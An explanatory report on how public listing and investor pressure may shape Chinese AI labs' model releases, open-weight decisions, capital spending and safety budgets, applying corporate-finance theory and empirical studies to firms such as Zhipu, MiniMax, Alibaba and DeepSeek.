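# How stock-market listing and shareholder pressure affect Chinese AI firms' releases and spending

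## Which Chinese AI firms are listed, and how a share price can affect a lab

China's best-known AI models come from both listed and unlisted companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are large internet groups whose shares have traded on stock exchanges for years. Zhipu and MiniMax are start-ups that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance, which owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok, has never listed, and neither have the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot. All eight develop large language models, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks for users.

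Managers of a listed firm answer to investors who can sell their shares at any time, while managers of a private lab (here, any AI developer whose shares do not trade publicly, whoever funds it) answer to a few backers. That difference might affect whether a lab gives its models away, how often it launches them, what it charges, how much it spends on computing power, and whether it holds back a model as too dangerous. It might also have little effect. It is hard to tell because the two groups differ in many other ways, including size, age and line of business.

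### The firms

| Firm | Listing | Main source of income | Flagship model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | New York, September 2014; Hong Kong, November 2019 | Online shopping, then cloud computing | Qwen4-Max |
| Tencent | Hong Kong, June 2004 | Games, advertising, payments | Hy4 |
| Baidu | Nasdaq (US), August 2005; Hong Kong, March 2021 | Search advertising and cloud services | Ernie family (newest: Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview) |
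| Zhipu | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | Model access and custom systems for businesses and developers | GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 | Consumer chat and video apps, paid model access | M4 |
| DeepSeek | None; reportedly preparing one in Shanghai | Paid model access | V4.1 family |
| Moonshot | None; reportedly preparing one in Hong Kong | Subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot, business licences | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
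| ByteDance | None | Advertising on its apps | Doubao family |

The five listed firms fund their AI work in different ways. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu can pay for it out of what they earn from shopping, games or search. Alibaba's AI-related products alone brought in 17.92 billion yuan (US$2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Zhipu's revenue for the whole of 2025 was 724 million yuan, about one twenty-fifth of that, and it lost 4.7 billion yuan. MiniMax took in 556 million yuan and lost 13.2 billion, although most of that loss was an accounting charge on financial liabilities. Without the charge, it lost about US$250 million. The figures for both start-ups come from *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了*, by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). Firms that lose several times their revenue depend on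 outside money, so the price investors will pay for their shares matters to them in a way it does not to Tencent.

Moonshot and DeepSeek, both unlisted, may soon go public. Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). It aims to complete the listing in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (2026). DeepSeek, which took outside money for the first time in 2026, has hired a bank to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, the exchange's board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). It plans a prospectus by the end of 2026 and trading in 2027, according to 孔's magazine article *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*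 (2026).

Listed companies have also invested in private labs. By 孔's account, Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round. Alibaba and Tencent each own part of Moonshot, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

### Shares, spending and model weights

A share is a slice of ownership in a company that entitles its holder to part of any profits the company pays out and, usually, a vote. A listing admits a company's shares to public trading on an exchange, and most firms sell new shares to the public at the same time, in an initial public offering (IPO). The company receives cash from that sale but not from later trading. If one investor buys a Zhipu share from another at ten times the IPO price, the seller gets all the money. A rising share price therefore adds nothing to a lab's budget by itself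 and can affect the lab only indirectly.

Two accounting terms recur in arguments about AI spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, which for these firms are mostly chips, servers and data centres. Free cash flow is the cash a company generates from its operations minus capex, though companies define it slightly differently. A firm that generates 100 from its operations and spends 120 on data centres has a free cash flow of minus 20. It may still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is used.

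A lab's net loss can be much smaller than its spending. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, against revenue of 475 million, yet its net loss was only about 715 million. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) repeats these figures from the US outlet The Information. Much of the gap is presumably due to spreading the cost of equipment over several years. The 11 billion also includes server rent, which firms often book as a running cost instead of capex, so a lab that rents its computing power can report lower capex than one that buys the same machines.

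A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model works; MiniMax's M4 has 2.74 trillion of them. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt the model. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's app or its paid interface for programmers (an API), which typically charges by the token, a fragment of text. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to keep weights closed, because other companies can host an open-weight model and compete with them for customers. But publishing the weights also has an obvious benefit, since many more people will then use the model and build on it.

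Listed Chinese AI firms have both published and withheld model weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). It promised smaller versions of the series soon (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, promising weights "in the coming days", and published them on 20 November (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). The sixteen-day gap makes it harder to measure how investors respond to openness, because they had known for two weeks that the weights were coming.

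### How a share price can reach a decision

There are five plausible routes:

- A higher share price makes new capital cheaper, because the firm gives up fewer shares for the same amount of money.
- Early investors who want to sell have a reason to press for decisions that lift the price before they do so.
- A firm that pays staff partly in shares can hire and keep researchers more easily while the price is rising.
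- A low price makes a firm cheaper to take over and strengthens shareholders who want the board to change course.
- A public price gives journalists, customers and employees a daily score for the company, which managers may try to protect.

A higher share price lets a company raise the same amount of money while diluting its existing owners less. In July 2026 Zhipu set out to raise HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). At its January IPO price of HK$116.20, Zhipu would have had to add about 270 million shares to the roughly 435 million it already had, cutting existing owners' stakes by more than a third. At ten times the IPO price, a level the shares were trading above in early July, raising the same sum would take about 27 million new shares and cut those stakes by about 6%. A manager who expects to need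 another such sale therefore has a strong reason to care about the share price beforehand, even if the company has plenty of cash today.

Investors who bought in before an IPO, and some who bought large blocks in it, usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. The first lock-ups at Zhipu and MiniMax ended on 8 and 9 July 2026. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) valued the released shares at US$11.5 billion. Before MiniMax's first lock-up ended, only about 5% of its shares could be traded, according to 钛媒体. This tradable portion is called the free float, and when it is so small, a modest amount of buying or selling can move the price a long way.

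Private labs have no daily share price, but they face some of the same pressures. DeepSeek lost researchers to ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi, and wanted its new funding partly to recruit and keep staff, according to *新股消息* (2026) from the Chinese finance site JRJ (金融界). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, used contracts to limit other pressures. Most outside investors in the first round hold their stakes through a partnership that Liang controls, according to 黄. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, so they can't outvote him or sell out soon after an IPO. It is therefore often more useful to compare the specific pressures each firm faces than to compare listed firms with private ones.

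### Three claims that are easy to confuse

MiniMax launched M4 late on 3 December 2026. By mid-morning the next day, its shares were up more than 40%, according to *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) in the business newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). The rise suggests that investors reacted to the launch. Showing that the stock market drives MiniMax's launches would also require evidence that managers expected such a reaction and would have decided differently without it.

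To tell from price data whether a company's shares reacted to news, a researcher needs to know when the news came out, how the shares moved, and how they would probably have moved anyway. The standard measure is the abnormal return, which is the share's move on the day minus the move predicted from its usual relation to the market. The subtraction matters here because Chinese AI stocks often rise and fall together. On the morning of 1 December, before anyone had seen M4, Zhipu was up 8.5% and MiniMax 4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026).

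M4 passes this test more easily than most launches, since MiniMax's shares made a huge jump while the market was falling, according to the newspaper China Fund News (中国基金报) in *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026). The size of the gain depends on the time of day. It peaked at 48%, according to the financial news site Caixin (财新网) in *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), but China Fund News put it at 34% before noon. The cause is even less clear, because MiniMax announced a stronger model, its prices and a version tuned for a new Huawei chip all at once, and had yet to publish the weights. The jump is therefore poor evidence that investors like open weights, cheap tokens or Chinese chips.

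Showing that managers expected a reaction requires evidence from before the decision, such as board papers, internal messages or testimony from people in the room. Outsiders rarely get this evidence, but they can often show that managers had every chance to know what investors wanted. According to 钛媒体, the bank JPMorgan summarised its conversations with American investors in July 2026, reporting that they wanted Chinese AI firms to provide proof "with dates" on cloud margins, revenue disclosure and the profitability of each sale. Executives at Zhipu and MiniMax could hardly have missed these demands, but that does not show whether they acted on them. Their statements on earnings calls are weak evidence either way, because they want to please the investors they are addressing.

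The most important claim, that a lab would have decided differently without shareholders, is also the hardest to support, because nobody can observe what the lab would have done. Researchers can instead compare a firm before and after its listing, or a listed firm with a similar private lab facing the same events. They can also study a firm whose share price moved sharply for reasons unrelated to its AI work. Each approach is imperfect. For example, firms that chose to list may already have been more commercial than those that did not, and a private lab planning an IPO next year may already be behaving as if it had listed.

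Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Pressure to show AI revenue could explain that decision, but so could a wish to stop competitors from hosting the model, which a private owner might share. Tencent, listed in the same city, published Hy4's weights four days later. Attributing Alibaba's choice to shareholders would require evidence that a privately owned Alibaba would have released the weights, which a share-price chart cannot provide.

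Investor pressure can also change a company's decision without moving its share price. If managers drop a plan because they expect investors to dislike it, the price data will show no reaction, and a study that looks only at market reactions will miss the effect.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation. Within one week in November 2026, Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max and Tencent released a smaller version of Hy4. Alibaba also lowered its API prices with the launch, according to the title of TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Rivals with no shareholders might do the same for fear of losing customers. If competition is the main force, private labs should launch models and cut prices in step with listed ones. Moonshot's release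 of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 fits that pattern.

Chip supply limits what any of these firms can do, whatever their investors want. 中国基金报 attributes much of M4's design to long-standing limits on advanced chips and memory, which make very large models hard to train. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Global Times reported that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that new capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of new models "more controllable". This implies that hardware has determined some of that pace. Where chips are the constraint, spending and launches should follow hardware deliveries more closely than the share price. The two influences can be hard to separate, though, because a firm with a high share price can raise the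 money to buy more chips.

State policy affects both listed and private firms. After Chinese regulators acted, Moonshot had to dismantle its overseas holding company before it could file for an IPO, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A national AI investment fund also took part in DeepSeek's first funding round, according to 孔. Changes caused by policy should occur around the time of official decisions and at several firms at once, including those with no public shareholders.

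Founders' own aims may also govern how a lab behaves. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed-source. At a private meeting with investors in 2026, he said that doubling the price of its API would nearly double revenue, since customers would use almost as much, but that the company had chosen not to maximise profit this way. 孔 reports both remarks. If such aims govern a lab, its conduct should stay much the same through funding rounds and an IPO, and a sharp change soon after either would be evidence against this explanation. Liang's words alone are weak evidence, since he was addressing people whose money he wanted, and professing restraint can help attract investors whether or not it is sincere.

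## What economic theory and studies of other companies predict

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can have a reason to sacrifice later profits to make this year's look better, even when investors are rational and nobody is fooled. Many economists in the 1980s thought that if investors value a company sensibly, this sacrifice would lower the company's true value and therefore its share price, so a manager who wants a high share price should just run the company well.

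### Stein's model

Earnings tend to persist, so investors use this year's figure to forecast later ones. A manager can raise this year's figure by dropping spending that would have paid off next year, which Stein treats as borrowing from next year at a bad rate of interest. The model assumes that investors see total earnings but not the borrowing, and that the manager cares at least a little about today's share price. The manager tries to maximise

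U = e₁ + πP + (1 − π) e₂ / (1 + r)

where e₁ is this year's earnings, which the firm pays out at once, P is the market value of the shares after that payment, e₂ is next year's earnings and r is the yearly return that shareholders require. The weight π runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the manager cares only about long-run value, and as π rises, today's price counts for more. Stein pictures a manager who will sell a fraction π of their shares today and keep the rest.

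Suppose a firm can spend 100 million yuan on work that will bring in 130 million next year, and shareholders require a 10% annual return. The future income is worth about 118 million today, so the firm should do the work. If the manager secretly cancels it, this year's earnings are 100 million higher. Investors know that earnings often change for temporary reasons, so they treat only a fifth of the unexpected increase, 20 million, as permanent. At a 10% return, an extra 20 million every year is worth 200 million, so the market value of the shares rises by that amount.

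If the manager puts a weight of 10% on today's price, cancelling is worth 100 million plus a tenth of 200 million, or 120 million. Doing the work is worth 90% of 118 million, about 106 million, so the manager cancels. With no weight on today's price, the manager would compare 100 million with 118 million and do the work. On these numbers, the manager turns down every hidden project that returns less than about 47%, although shareholders would gain from anything above 10%.

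Rational investors will expect this and mark down the reported earnings, but that does not remove the incentive to cut. Once investors assume that every manager has cancelled 100 million of useful work, a manager who does the work reports 100 million less than they expect, and the company's market value falls by 200 million because investors cannot distinguish this manager from one who made the cut and still had a bad year. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers did not cut and investors did not suspect them of it, but as soon as investors stopped suspecting, each manager would have a reason to cut.

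π is higher when a company faces a takeover threat, ties pay to its share price, has shareholders who need to sell soon, or needs to issue new shares. It should therefore be higher at Zhipu than at Tencent, which funds itself.

The pressure also depends on how much investors infer from current earnings, which is a lot for a mature business and very little for a start-up whose main product does not exist yet. A money manager told Stein that analysts joked about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." This suggests that investors put little pressure on Zhipu and MiniMax to show a profit. But if investors base their forecasts on revenue growth or model launches instead, managers have the same reason to inflate those. Aghion and Stein describe a similar choice between growth and profit margins, with investors shifting their emphasis from one to the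 other over time.

For a group like Alibaba, the two influences conflict. Shopping profits reduce its need to sell shares, but investors also watch those profits, and managers may cut the AI unit's spending to protect them. Stein thought a research business might be better off separate from a mature one for this reason, and cited the US chipmaker Analog Devices. In the early 1980s, the company invested in outside technology firms whose losses did not appear in its own income statement. A 1985 change in accounting rules required it to include them. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. This is only one example, but a listed firm with a stake in a private lab, as Alibaba has in Moonshot, might value the same separation if accounting rules allow it.

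### Spending that investors can see but cannot judge

Stein's assumption that investors cannot see the investment is reasonable for staff time or customer service, but not for a new data centre. *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment...* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) covers both cases. When investors cannot observe how much a firm puts into long-run projects, a manager who cares about today's share price invests too little, as in Stein's model. When investors can observe the amount but not how productive it will be, the manager invests too much.

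Firms may overinvest to convince investors that their projects are good. Good projects give firms more reason to invest, so investors take heavy investment as a sign of good projects. Suppose a strong lab would ideally spend 100 and a weak one 60. If investors treated a budget of 100 as proof of strength, the weak lab might also spend 100, wasting some money to raise its share price. The strong lab can set itself apart only by spending so much, say 130, that copying it would cost the weak lab more than it would gain from a higher share price. The extra 30 is wasted, even though investors correctly identify the stronger lab.

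In both of these models, investors are rational. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, study what happens when they are not. In their catering theory, investors temporarily overvalue certain kinds of investment, and managers supply more of them to lift the price while the enthusiasm lasts. The firm keeps investing until the last yuan spent adds only 1/γ yuan of true value, where

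γ = 1 + αq / (q + p)

Here α is the degree of overvaluation, q is the rate at which shareholders need to sell, and p is the rate at which the mispricing fades. If investors overvalue the firm by 40% and q equals p, γ is 1.2 and the firm will accept a project that adds 0.83 yuan of value for each yuan spent. If they undervalue it by 40%, γ is 0.8 and the firm will turn down any project that adds less than 1.25 yuan per yuan spent. This can happen even if the firm sells no new shares, so catering can affect a company with plenty of cash.

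Polk and Sapienza tested the theory on American companies' accounts from 1963 to 2000. They could not observe mispricing directly, so they estimated it from the part of reported earnings that neither cash nor the firm's usual accounting pattern explains. Earlier research had found that firms with a lot of these earnings tend to have poor share returns afterwards, which suggests that they were overpriced. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the measure was associated with extra investment of about 2% of a firm's capital, or 7% of the average investment rate. The effect was still about 5% of the average among firms that issued no shares. It was about twice as strong in research-heavy firms as in others, and about 50% stronger in firms whose shares changed hands quickly. Firms that invested unusually heavily also had low returns later. Polk and Sapienza acknowledge that the measure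 is the weak point, because some unmeasured risk could explain the same pattern.

### A prediction for AI firms

AI developers' capex fits Bebchuk and Stole's second case well. Firms report it in their accounts and sometimes announce it years ahead, as Alibaba did with its multi-year AI budget, but investors may wait years to learn whether the chips earned back their cost. Similarly, anyone can see that a model has launched and look up its test scores, but they can only guess at its eventual profits.

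Safety spending, meaning staff, computing power and outside testing devoted to finding and reducing dangerous model behaviour, is closer to Stein's case. Firms can include it in general research costs, where investors cannot see it separately, and its best result is that an accident does not happen. Together, the two models predict that pressure from the share price will increase capex and launches and reduce this hidden safety spending. The prediction does not cover safety measures that investors can easily see. A public pledge such as Zhipu's is easy to sign, and a firm under pressure might do so willingly.

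When a lab holds a model back, investors can see the delay but not the reason for it. A lab that postpones a launch because of a dangerous test result may look just like one whose model is not good enough yet. Its managers could explain the delay, but a lab with a disappointing model could give the same explanation. Stein's reasoning therefore suggests that a listed firm will hold models back less often than its managers would choose to if they did not care about the current share price.

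The strongest evidence against the prediction would be a lab that spent a larger share of its research budget on undisclosed safety work after listing, while similar private labs did not. It would also be evidence against it if firms cut capital spending and launches but protected their safety teams just before selling new shares, when the share price matters most. If private labs with patient owners buy as many chips and do as little safety work as listed labs, something other than listing explains the pattern.

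A rule requiring firms to publish comparable figures for safety spending would test the mechanism. The theory predicts that spending would rise if investors valued the work. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2023) provides some related evidence, finding that firms with long-term projects invested more when investors got better long-term information. But if investors see no value in safety work, publishing the figures could also lead firms to cut that spending.

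### Research after a company goes public

Comparing companies before and after their IPOs can mislead, because a firm may choose to list just after a breakthrough and then return to normal. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compares American firms that completed an IPO with firms that filed for one and then withdrew. Firms that withdraw may also be unusual, so the paper uses movements in the Nasdaq share index during the two months after filing. A falling market makes firms more likely to withdraw, but a two-month dip should have little other effect on the quality of their research over the next five years. As a check, the paper also examines Nasdaq movements outside the filing period and finds no link to later innovation.

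Going public reduced the novelty of firms' patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less novel work. The firms also hired new inventors and bought other companies, and within five years acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios. An AI lab that followed this pattern would launch as many models as before but take fewer risks in its own research, and counting its launches would not reveal the change.

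This does not necessarily mean that listing is bad for innovation overall. Bernstein (2012) points out in *IPOs and Innovation* that the chance of an IPO may encourage people to start firms, and that inventors who leave may do good work elsewhere.

Other patent studies disagree about the effect of listing. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018) also found in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* that listed firms' patents built more on existing knowledge, and they consider investors' shorter horizons a key reason. But Acharya and Xu found in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* that in industries that depend on outside finance, listed firms had more, better and more novel patents than similar private firms. In industries that can fund themselves, listed firms had no significant advantage. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on outside finance, so the extra money from listing could matter more than the extra pressure.

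### Whether listed firms invest less

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using accounts from 2001 to 2011. The private firms added fixed assets worth 6.8% of their total assets each year on average, against 3.7% for the listed firms. They also responded more to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, compared with about 0.3% for listed firms.

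Two further results make it more likely that shareholders caused the gap, though the gap alone does not show this. Firms that listed without raising new money invested less in the five years after listing than in the five years before. And in industries where share prices barely react to earnings news, listed and private firms responded equally to new opportunities, as expected if the gap comes from managers trying to protect the share price.

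The largest tenth of listed firms, however, responded to new opportunities even more strongly than the private firms did. Alibaba and Tencent are more like these firms than like the mostly small listed firms in the matched sample, so the average result is a poor guide to what they will do.

*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) reached quite different conclusions using a representative sample of US corporate tax returns. It found that listed and private firms invested about equally in physical assets, but listed firms spent roughly 50% more on research and development relative to their assets. This gap shrank when shareholders pressed harder for earnings but did not disappear. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), also found that research took a larger share of firms' investment after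 an IPO, and that firms that left the stock market cut it back.

Asker and colleagues' data did not include research spending, which explains part of the disagreement, but not the different results for physical assets. Feldman and colleagues' findings are compatible with Bernstein's, since a firm can spend more on research while choosing safer projects. Bebchuk and Stole's model roughly predicts this combination, because investors can see the size of a research budget more easily than the quality of the research it funds. But easier access to money would also explain the larger budgets, and the tax data alone cannot separate the two explanations.

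Gilje and Taillard's study of American natural gas producers, *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, supports the financing explanation. Private producers in the study adjusted their drilling when it was cheap to do so, but sold capital-intensive opportunities to listed companies. Training large AI models also takes a lot of capital, so listing may help a lab pursue projects it would otherwise have to give up.

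### What executives admit, and what frequent reporting does

Studies of investment rarely show why firms made their decisions. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked American finance executives about their reasons and analysed answers from 401 firms. Of these executives, 78% said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings. The executives also said they would rather change real business decisions than make permitted accounting adjustments. Asker and colleagues note that most would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' forecast for the quarter.

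Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and their answers may differ from what they do at work. Still, managers rarely admit to something so unflattering, and they had little reason to invent it. The survey supports Stein's assumption that managers care about the current share price, but it cannot measure how much investment was lost.

Changes in American reporting rules make it possible to estimate how frequent reporting affects investment. Regulators required yearly accounts from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, though some stock exchanges had demanded frequent reports earlier. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compared firms that had to start reporting more often with firms whose schedule stayed the same. Firms that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in fixed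 assets by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, and the cut lasted at least five years. They had typically invested about 9% of assets a year, according to the finance magazine CFO, so the cut was roughly a fifth of their investment.

After firms began reporting more often, their productivity and sales growth fell, and the investment cuts came mainly in industries where investments take a long time to pay off. Both results suggest that managers gave up worthwhile projects. If more frequent reports had only stopped managers from wasting money, the firms should have become more productive.

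In a British study summarised by Kraft and colleagues, Nallareddy and colleagues found that investment did not fall when European rules made listed firms publish extra statements between their half-yearly accounts. However, 94% of the British firms that had to start publishing the statements left out quarterly sales and earnings figures, so investors had no new profit number to react to. The result suggests that extra reports do little harm by themselves, but it is weak evidence about the effect of publishing quarterly profit figures.

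Bebchuk has also come to doubt that short-termism does much damage overall. *Short-termism* (Smithers, 2021) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Bebchuk argues that short-termism "has not produced the predicted deterioration and decline".

The American reporting study raises a problem for the prediction about AI firms, because firms under pressure built fewer factories even though investors can see a new factory. Stein expected plant and equipment to be among the last things managers would cut, and in Bebchuk and Stole's second case managers invest too much in them. Kraft and colleagues' explanation is that investors see weak early profits and cannot tell a slow project from a bad one. Asker and colleagues' model also shows that managers can invest too little even when investors know exactly how much the firm is investing.

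Whether pressure raises or lowers visible spending therefore seems to depend on how investors interpret that spending. Pressure should raise it if they see a large data centre budget as a sign of good prospects, and lower it if they mainly see a drag on profits. Theory thus supports the prediction that listed AI firms will neglect hidden safety work more strongly than the prediction that they will spend more on chips. But there is little direct evidence that they will neglect safety work, because none of these studies measures safety spending. The closest evidence is Bernstein's result on patent novelty, which is a different kind of hidden quality.

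### Founder control and an AI boom

All the American studies of listing and investment use data from before the current AI boom, and most of the companies in them were not much like a Chinese AI lab. The private firms were especially unlike DeepSeek or Moonshot. Asker and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of larger private American firms had fewer than ten shareholders. A private lab preparing an IPO may not escape shareholder pressure as those firms did, which would narrow the gap between listed and private labs.

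Founder control should reduce the pressure on a listed firm. A founder with most of the votes need not fear a takeover or dismissal, and so puts less weight on today's share price in Stein's model. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, an early draft of the patent study, Bernstein (2011) found that novelty fell less after an IPO when the chief executive also chaired the board, a rough sign that a manager is hard to remove. But a founder who must sell new shares next year to pay for chips will still want a high price.

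The boom may matter more because it changes what investors reward. In Polk and Sapienza's study, the link between apparent overpricing and investment was about 70% stronger in 1998–2000, at the height of the dot-com bubble, than over the whole period studied. During such a boom, concern for the share price may lead a firm to take on the large, slow projects that short-termism would normally discourage. A founder with a long-term plan and a founder catering to investors might then both spend heavily on chips, and their companies' accounts would look much the same.

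A fall in AI share prices would help show whether firms are catering to investors or following a founder's long-term plan. Catering theory predicts that firms will cut AI investment when investors turn pessimistic, even if their cash, chip supply and customers have not changed. A founder who is following a long-term plan and can pay for it without selling shares would probably keep investing.

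## What shareholders can see and what they can do: disclosure rules and voting power

Shareholders need information to press managers and enough votes to remove them. China's listed AI firms follow different disclosure rules, and at several a founder or group of insiders has far more power than their shareholding would suggest.

### How often firms must report

Hong Kong and New York let Chinese AI firms report half as often as Shanghai does.

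| Market | Financial reports required | Deadline | AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Main Board | Annual and half-year results | Three months after year-end; two months after the half-year | Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax |
| Shanghai STAR Market | Annual, half-year, first-quarter and third-quarter reports | Four months after year-end; two months after the half-year; one month after each quarter | Zhipu and MiniMax, if their planned listings go ahead |
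| New York, for foreign issuers | Annual report and half-year figures | Four months after year-end; six months after the half-year | Alibaba, Baidu |

Baidu entered Hong Kong with a secondary listing, which left its US reports as the main ones.

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu publish quarterly results voluntarily. They would find it hard to stop, because investors would probably take it as a sign of bad news. Managers can still choose which AI figures to publish beyond the standard accounts. For example, no accounting standard defines "AI-related products", so Alibaba decides which revenue to include in that category and could change the definition.

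Zhipu published its first annual results as a listed firm, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, on 31 March 2026, Hong Kong's deadline. (Knowledge Atlas Technology was Zhipu's registered English name until it became Z.AI later in 2026.) The exchange required no more accounts until the end of August. On 29 May, the shares reached HK$1,993, about 17 times their IPO price, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). Between reports, investors had to judge the firm largely on its launches, test rankings, prices and any figures its managers volunteered.

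### What a Shanghai listing would add

On 1 June 2026, Zhipu's board proposed a second listing, on the STAR Market. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) sets out a plan to raise 15 billion yuan by issuing new shares equal to 2% to 8% of the company's total shares after the issue. MiniMax announced a similar plan at the end of May. Zhipu had not completed the STAR Market listing by 30 November. Its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), still showed 224.5 million unlisted shares, all of which would become mainland-traded shares on listing.

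The most obvious change from a Shanghai listing would be two extra reports a year, each with sales and profit figures. That is closer to the American change that Kraft and colleagues studied, after which firms invested less, than to the British one, where most firms left sales and earnings out of their quarterly reports. If Zhipu or MiniMax lists in Shanghai well before the other, researchers could check whether the firm that reports more often starts to invest less. The test would be imperfect because that firm would also have billions of yuan in new money to spend. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, as has been reported, it would publish quarterly results from the start.

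Other Shanghai rules could make founders more patient. If a company is unprofitable when it joins the STAR Market, its controlling shareholders must hold their pre-offering shares for three full financial years, unless it makes a profit sooner. For the following two years, they may sell at most 2% of the company a year. In Stein's model, a manager who cannot sell soon gives less weight to the current share price. The rule would matter at Zhipu because the founders' group holds most of its stake in shares that would become mainland-traded.

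Zhipu also proposed a three-year plan to stabilise its share price after a Shanghai listing. Under most such mainland plans, the company, its controlling shareholders and its managers promise to buy shares if the price stays below net assets per share. If Zhipu's shares trade near their 2026 price, such a promise would have little effect.

### What the accounts leave out

Firms that raise money in Hong Kong have to tell shareholders how they use it, which gives an unusually direct view of AI spending. By 29 May, less than five months after its IPO, Zhipu had spent HK$2.06 billion of the HK$4.90 billion it had raised after costs. About HK$1.35 billion went on research into general-purpose models and HK$337 million on the platform where it sells access to them. Most of the rest went on working capital, and a small amount went on business partnerships and investments.

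Zhipu does not report safety spending separately, and its Shanghai plan has no heading for it either. The plan assigns 12 billion yuan to foundation models, 2 billion to the platform and 1 billion to working capital. Shareholders therefore cannot tell whether Zhipu spends a tenth of its research budget on safety or almost nothing. More frequent reports would help only if they also broke the spending down further.

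### Shanghai's criteria for AI developers

On 17 June 2026, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's Guideline No. 10 (*上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*) set out how developers of large models can list on the STAR Market before they have substantial revenue. It applies the market's "fifth standard", which has no revenue or profit threshold.

The exchange created the fifth standard in 2019, and all 20 companies that had used it by mid-2025 were drug developers, according to *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (智谱资讯, 2026), a repost of a 21st Century Business Herald article. To qualify, a drug developer needs permission to start Phase II trials, the middle stage of human testing, for at least one main product, so it can list years before it sells anything. An AI developer must already have launched at least one model product that people use on a large scale.

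Zhipu may not need this route because its 2025 revenue was more than twice the 300 million yuan that another STAR Market standard requires. Even so, Shanghai Securities News' *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* named Zhipu and MiniMax as the expected first beneficiaries, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and three other private labs as possible later applicants.

Article 4 requires applicants to show that they lead their industry technically. Their evidence must include their rankings over the past year in mainstream Chinese and foreign model evaluations. This gives labs a fairly strong incentive to do well on benchmarks. Rankings are relative and go out of date quickly, so a lab that expects to apply next spring has a reason to release a competitive model this winter, and perhaps to tune it for the best-known tests. Article 7 adds to this incentive by requiring a prominent position in the industry.

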